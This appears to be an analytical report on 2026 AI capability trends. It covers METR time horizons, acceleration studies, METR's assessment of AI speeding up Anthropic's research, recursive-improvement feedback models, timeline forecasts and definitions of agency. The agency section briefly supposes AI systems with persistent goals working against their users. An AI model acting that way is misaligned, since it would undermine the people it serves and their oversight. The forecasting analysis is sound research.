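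A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the right comparison is a new hire or freelancer, because the people METR timed didn't know the projects beforehand. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can be much higher or lower on a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

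These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
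| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR used its original tasks for the first three rows and a revised set for the others, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Over seven years the horizon grew about 20,000-fold, or just over 14 doublings.

### The acceleration of 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted a constant doubling time of about seven months to models from 2019 to early 2025. But OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, late in that period. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up around that time.

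The study, from April 2026, used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, which represents constant progress. The second was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was a straight line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upward. They ranged from a line with a small logarithmic term, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

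A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted new data. They fitted it to the models released up to some date, compared its forecasts with later models, then added one more release and repeated this. Their main score was the typical forecast error over the following six months.

The two independent lines did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models jumped once in performance, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on these conditions in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

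Several of the upward-bending curves predicted some of the measures almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The study also cannot isolate the cause, because within a few months developers had expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

The acceleration was therefore both a jump and a change of slope. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's essay from early 2026, estimates that the doubling time for recent models is about 3.5 months and calculates that two years at this pace put AI about two years ahead of the seven-month trend. No single model accounts for that lead. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in August 2025 that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps, despite a great expansion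 of reinforcement learning. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by that date, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that.

In early 2024 nobody could have fitted the second line, because there were no reasoning models yet, and anyone extending the old trend would have underestimated progress. Once a few reasoning models existed, the second line predicted their successors well.

### How firm the trend is

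The estimated pace of progress depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, this lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024.

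Measurement also became harder as fewer tasks remained that models couldn't do. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A correction to the statistical method then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR (2026) warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to how they were analyzed. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

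METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new and harder tasks. It reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is about 110 days, between the two figures from January, so the faster pace continued through 2026 with no clear sign of further acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning used up more of developers' compute, but it hadn't arrived by November.

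Later that month, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the ranges around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, and real growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

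Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with reading the scale literally. They reanalysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. However, when they estimated ability directly from performance on all the tasks, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, so the trend still measures ability on these tasks even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

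### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

Growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-curve, which rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. This curve matches the data more closely than METR's exponential does, and its inflection point falls on 6 June 2025.

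The curve's close fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper measures errors in the horizon itself, while METR measures them in its logarithm. On the paper's scale, a 20% error for a three-hour model is 36 minutes and a 100% error for GPT-4 is about four minutes, so the most recent models largely determine the curve. The forecast failed quickly. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so an inflection point at that time implies a ceiling a little above three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks.

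Their second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, so ability can keep rising after one curve levels off as long as the other is still rising. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. The model's projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November results show no flattening. Even the seven-month trend, starting from one hour in early 2025, would have reached only about five hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had passed that in February.

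Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, without making a firm forecast of their own. Part of their argument still holds. If a series of separate advances has sustained the growth, it will last only while new ones keep arriving. One possible source of new advances is AI's own contribution to research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the revised data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts, so the past data can't show whether the growth will last.

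### Work that is hard to check

Both measurements may overstate the general pace of progress. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Testers also prefer such tasks, because automatic scoring is cheap and objective. So training improves models fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Epoch AI warns that this may be true of its own study, because the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics.

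METR's follow-up work also found exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting levels. But METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. METR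 has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their models perform on their staff's real research tasks, and argues that the gap is enormous. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's (about six hours compared with nine minutes for Google). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation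 implied. This claim matters more for forecasting, because a constant gap would not change the growth rate.

The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for his ratios. He reconstructed the long horizons from ECI scores, and they are not METR's measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of the assigned tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach it. Still, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The measured acceleration is good evidence about checkable technical work, but much weaker evidence about work such as choosing a research direction or managing people, which an AI would also need to do to transform the economy.

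### Mythos Preview and ARC-AGI-3

Two events in 2026 looked like jumps in AI progress. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

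By AI Impacts' definition, this is a discontinuity of about 0.6 years, far below the group's ten-year threshold. It is still substantial in a field this fast, since the trend was little more than a year old. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise calls the model a step up in an area that was already improving rapidly. A version from partway through training was close to GPT-5.5, so the company had an intermediate model partway through what outsiders saw as one leap.

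The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a known weakness in software. Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The next model, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at hacking, and METR (2026) judged its results on software and research tasks consistent with progress roughly on trend.

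The other apparent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

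AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of a rise from near zero, but the formula for success on a task with k steps, p^k, gives a very rough estimate. Whatever the number of steps, raising the success rate from 1% to 70% requires about 13 times fewer errors per step, which would also make the time horizon about 13 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about 13 months. It took eight, so progress on this test was perhaps five months ahead of METR's trend. The real scoring is more complicated than the formula, and developers could target the test once it was public. Scores can also depend heavily on things other than the model, since changing the software added 30 points. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% in eight months doesn't by itself require a break in the broader trend, and METR's horizons show no break over the same months.

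### Cotra's missed forecast

Progress can follow a smooth curve and still surprise people who watch it closely. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on it being under about 15 hours and 20% on it being over about 40. Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

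Going from five hours to 12 is about one and a quarter doublings, which should have taken almost nine months on the seven-month trend and five months on the four-month trend. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after its predecessor, so it was about six months ahead of the slower trend and two and a half months ahead of the faster one. Cotra knew about both trends and had placed her forecast between them, so much of the surprise came from uncertainty about the slope.

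The measurement was also very noisy. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the advance on the previous model could have been almost nothing or huge. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that at 80% reliability the model was on the existing trend line. Cotra put more weight on which tasks the model had solved. Of the 19 tasks expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once.

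In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast she had abandoned. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed the tasks. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 70 hours by November, so either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length.

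Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project splits into parts fairly easily, and a project that takes years almost always has to be split. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies might manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on work of any length. A steadily rising horizon would have a sudden effect once it passed that point. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

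## Whether AI doing AI research breaks the trend

If AI does part of the work of improving AI, each better system helps build the next one sooner. The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 and predicted that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The feedback is the main reason to expect recent trends to bend sharply upward. By 2026, AI was doing enough research at the leading developers for METR to look for the effect in one company's data.

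### What each doubling costs

If AI does all of a company's research and the number of chips never changes, progress can come only from better software. When the software becomes twice as capable, the same chips do twice as much useful work, and the company's research runs twice as fast. But the AI has already used the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes more work.

Suppose the first doubling of software capability takes a year. If the second needs twice as much work, it also takes a year, because the research now runs at double speed, and progress stays steady. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 18 months, and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it takes nine months, and at the same rate the third takes less than seven. Without extra compute, progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

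In the accelerating case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If every doubling followed this pattern, capability would become unlimited after 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 years. Real research would reach some limit first, such as the time a training run takes or the most that any software could get out of the chips.

Strictly, this progress is continuous, even though it keeps accelerating, because each advance is close to what one would predict from the latest rate of progress. But outsiders see only the company's released models. If it releases one every six months, the model at 18 months is about 1.6 times as capable as its predecessor, and the one at three and a half years is more than five times as capable as its own predecessor. Progress this fast is no better than a jump for a government that needs a year to pass a law. Outsiders may also be a generation behind.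 Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

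The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at that rate produces nearly as much progress as two years did before, so Anthropic is almost a year ahead of its old trend.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

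Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people do research, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

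Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. A reader would need both to test the 80% figure, which is an informed guess. The 1.9 at least comes from a graph that METR was able to publish.

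Anthropic's own numbers support the same conclusion. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

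The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Public models alone would leave room for that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But there may have been a jump as well as a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. To do this, dprkay had to guess which family an unnamed model belongs to. If the redrawn graph is right, part of the 1.9 reflects a single advance that won't repeat every year.

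### Reasoning training as a rival explanation

AI research assistants may not be the main cause of the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page that now includes comments on METR's assessment, looks at each developer's trend separately. The industry's acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, came from OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's scores didn't change this way until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have gotten the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

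This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its warning that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. If AI were greatly speeding up research at every leading developer, the industry's best scores would probably have accelerated a second time. METR's time horizons show no clear sign of that either.

METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has kept progress fast since then. METR had evidence on this that its critics haven't seen. A boost from reinforcement learning should fade, as *METR Time Horizons* forecast, while feedback from AI doing AI research should keep making the slope steeper. A constant slope at Anthropic through 2027 would therefore be evidence for nostalgebraist's account.

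### Cotra's labour calculation

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add together. If algorithms used to contribute two units of growth a year and compute one, the total was three. Doubling that to six while compute still contributes one would require five units from algorithms, 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would need to improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share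 of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

research output = √(labour × compute)

If compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the human workforce still grows at about the old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the required multiple of labour may be about ten, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

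A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work as one person.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If we start with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and credit AI with 80% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.32 times as fast. The same steps then give only a two- to threefold labour gain, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

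The result depends just as much on weighting labour and compute equally. METR's Thomas Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If labour had an exponent of one third, the range would be 8 to 27. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so the tenfold figure can't be evidence that it did. Showing that would require a separate measurement of how much AI helps researchers.

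### How much AI helps researchers

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. The figure comes from informal polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People can misjudge even the direction of the effect. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with the tools.

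Gains in speed also overstate gains in the value of the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times. In Anthropic's own staff survey in March, the median gain was four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was then as useful as having all the technical staff work at four times their normal speed.

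Kwa (2026) instead uses code output to estimate the gain. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. When they are hard to substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other tasks, so an eightfold rise in code implies that coding has become much more than eight times as fast.

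Counting lines of code could overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code for the same function and researchers may ask for charts and web pages they would never have written by hand. After a rough correction for longer code, a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives a gain of about 2. On the other hand, if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

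Better models, and help with tasks other than coding, could explain part of the difference between 2.5 in the spring and ten in October. But a fourfold rise in about six months would be extraordinary, so the tenfold figure is probably too high or Kwa's is too low.

### Where compute could hold research back

Under Cotra's square-root formula, enough labour can make research go arbitrarily fast on the same chips. That is doubtful, because researchers with more ideas still have to test them. AI does remove some delays. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement. But running those experiments still requires chips, even if AI writes the code quickly.

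The economists' formula for combining human and AI work allows for this when one applies it to labour and compute:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labour and C is compute for experiments, all starting at 1, and a lower ρ again makes one input a poorer substitute for the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cotra's. With compute held at 1, it gives these results:

| ρ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
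|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cotra's formula) | 3.2 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |

If AI has really made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, the bottom row is too pessimistic. The first two rows both fit, but in one, more AI labour always helps, while in the other, research has already reached more than half the speed that any amount of labour could give it.

Compute isn't fixed in practice either. Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year. With Greenblatt's weights, that alone would multiply the combined input to research by about 1.6 each year. A bottleneck would then limit how much faster research can advance than the chip supply grows, but it wouldn't stop research from advancing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the supporting analysis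 is redacted.

### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the assessment. He thinks it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. To assess this, he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
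2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

He now thinks AI supplies labour much more readily than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful work. He is also somewhat more confident than before that labour can raise total effort. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists defend. Bottlenecks could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may work better only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could never discover them.

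Davidson's view of the last stage has changed only a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same effort. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should treat the speed-up as stronger evidence that research effort is highly productive. That follows for the recent past, but the success of one training method is weak evidence about whether the next will be as productive.

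Davidson doesn't give numbers for the stages, but hypothetical ones show how sensitive the result is to them. Suppose each doubling of capability gives three doublings of labour, each doubling of labour gives half a doubling of effort, and each doubling of effort gives 0.6 of a doubling of capability. One doubling of capability then leads to another 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of a doubling. Each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so progress slows. If each doubling of labour gave 0.6 of a doubling of effort instead of 0.5, the product would be 1.08, and progress would accelerate.

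Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not accelerate. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment.

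The group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the group's members now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Previously even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The members also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

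They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
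| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company. The first method also relies on research judgement, which, as Newsroom America notes, is hard to train because results take a long time to confirm.

The earliest date needs particular caution. For that forecast, the group assumed that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. The model may well have been wrong, as the group concludes, and others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to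 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so the measurement could also be too high. If the true effect is nearer Greenblatt's range, the model was not far off, and the later dates it gave in the older forecast would deserve more weight.

The forecasts also depend on what the companies choose to do. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that on 12 September, while METR was still examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly.

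## What counts as agency, and what "scaling alone" means

Researchers who disagree about whether a larger language model would become an agent often mean different things by "agent". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that a system completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. AI researchers often leave subjective experience and moral responsibility out of their definitions, as Facal notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), a report on a conference about AI and philosophy. Forecasters can leave them out too, because an AI could transform the economy without either.

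### Properties that the word covers

Four properties matter most to the forecasting debate:

- Planning is comparing possible futures before acting.
- Goal-directed behaviour steers toward an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change.
- Autonomy is the ability to work for a long time without help.
- Persistent goals are a system's own goals, which it carries from one task to the next whatever its instructions are.

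A system can have some of these properties without the others. A satellite navigation program plans, because it compares many routes before it recommends one, but it does nothing until a driver enters a destination. A bacterium reliably avoids harmful chemicals without comparing possible futures.

Planning is the hardest of these to recognise from a system's behaviour. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung points out that a system can choose an action in two ways. It may represent how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, then pick the action with the highest expected value. Or it may act from habit, having learned which action tends to work in which situation, without representing the outcome. A chess player who calculates an opening and one who remembers it from a book may play the same moves until an opponent does something the book doesn't cover. Language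 models are trained on a great many books, so a good plan for a familiar task is weak evidence that a model compared possible outcomes.

A system can also pursue goals without having any of its own. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2026 working paper from the University of Michigan, notes that users can rarely specify every step of a task in advance. They can instead give an AI the end goal and let it work out the plan and the sub-goals. A system that did this well for any goal could transform the economy even if it kept none of those goals afterwards. Persistent goals matter more to whether an AI would work against its users, though an agent can also do harm while pursuing a goal a user gave it.

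### Dennett's intentional stance

One approach to goals is to ask when attributing them to a system helps predict its behaviour. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its next move by tracing the currents through its circuits (the physical stance) or by following its program step by step (the design stance). Neither method is practical against a good program. The player does better with the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has information about the board and the goal of winning, working out its best move, and expecting it to make that move.

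Dennett answers the obvious objection that the stance works on anything by pointing out that it doesn't always give us new predictions. His example in *True Believers* (1981) is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew this beforehand and chose the belief and the desire to fit. With the chess computer, the stance gives people predictions they have no other practical way of making.

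His reply also shows why the stance is harder to use on a language model. A chess player knows the computer's goal before the game starts. Researchers studying a new model are still trying to find out its goals, and after seeing how it behaves, they could find a goal to fit almost any behaviour.

### Changing the effects of an action

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues offer an experimental test for agency. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

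Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left. The same switch should happen if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that simply preferred the right-hand side would carry on as before.

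Kenton and colleagues generalise this into a procedure that changes parts of a system and records what adapts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. During reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour adapts to the effects of its actions, but after training its parameters stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished model.

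Language models complicate this because they can respond to new information in their input. Suppose a user tells the model that on a particular computer, the "delete" command saves a file and the "save" command deletes it. If the model then outputs "delete" to keep the file, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without any change to its parameters.

### From a thermostat to a chatbot with tools

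Dennett counts a thermostat as having beliefs, though he considers it an extreme and rather trivial case. It behaves as if it wanted the room warm, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it is specific to heat. He then imagines adding an eye that can see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything else and its beliefs become more definite. On this view, agency comes in degrees, and there is no exact point at which a growing system acquires it.

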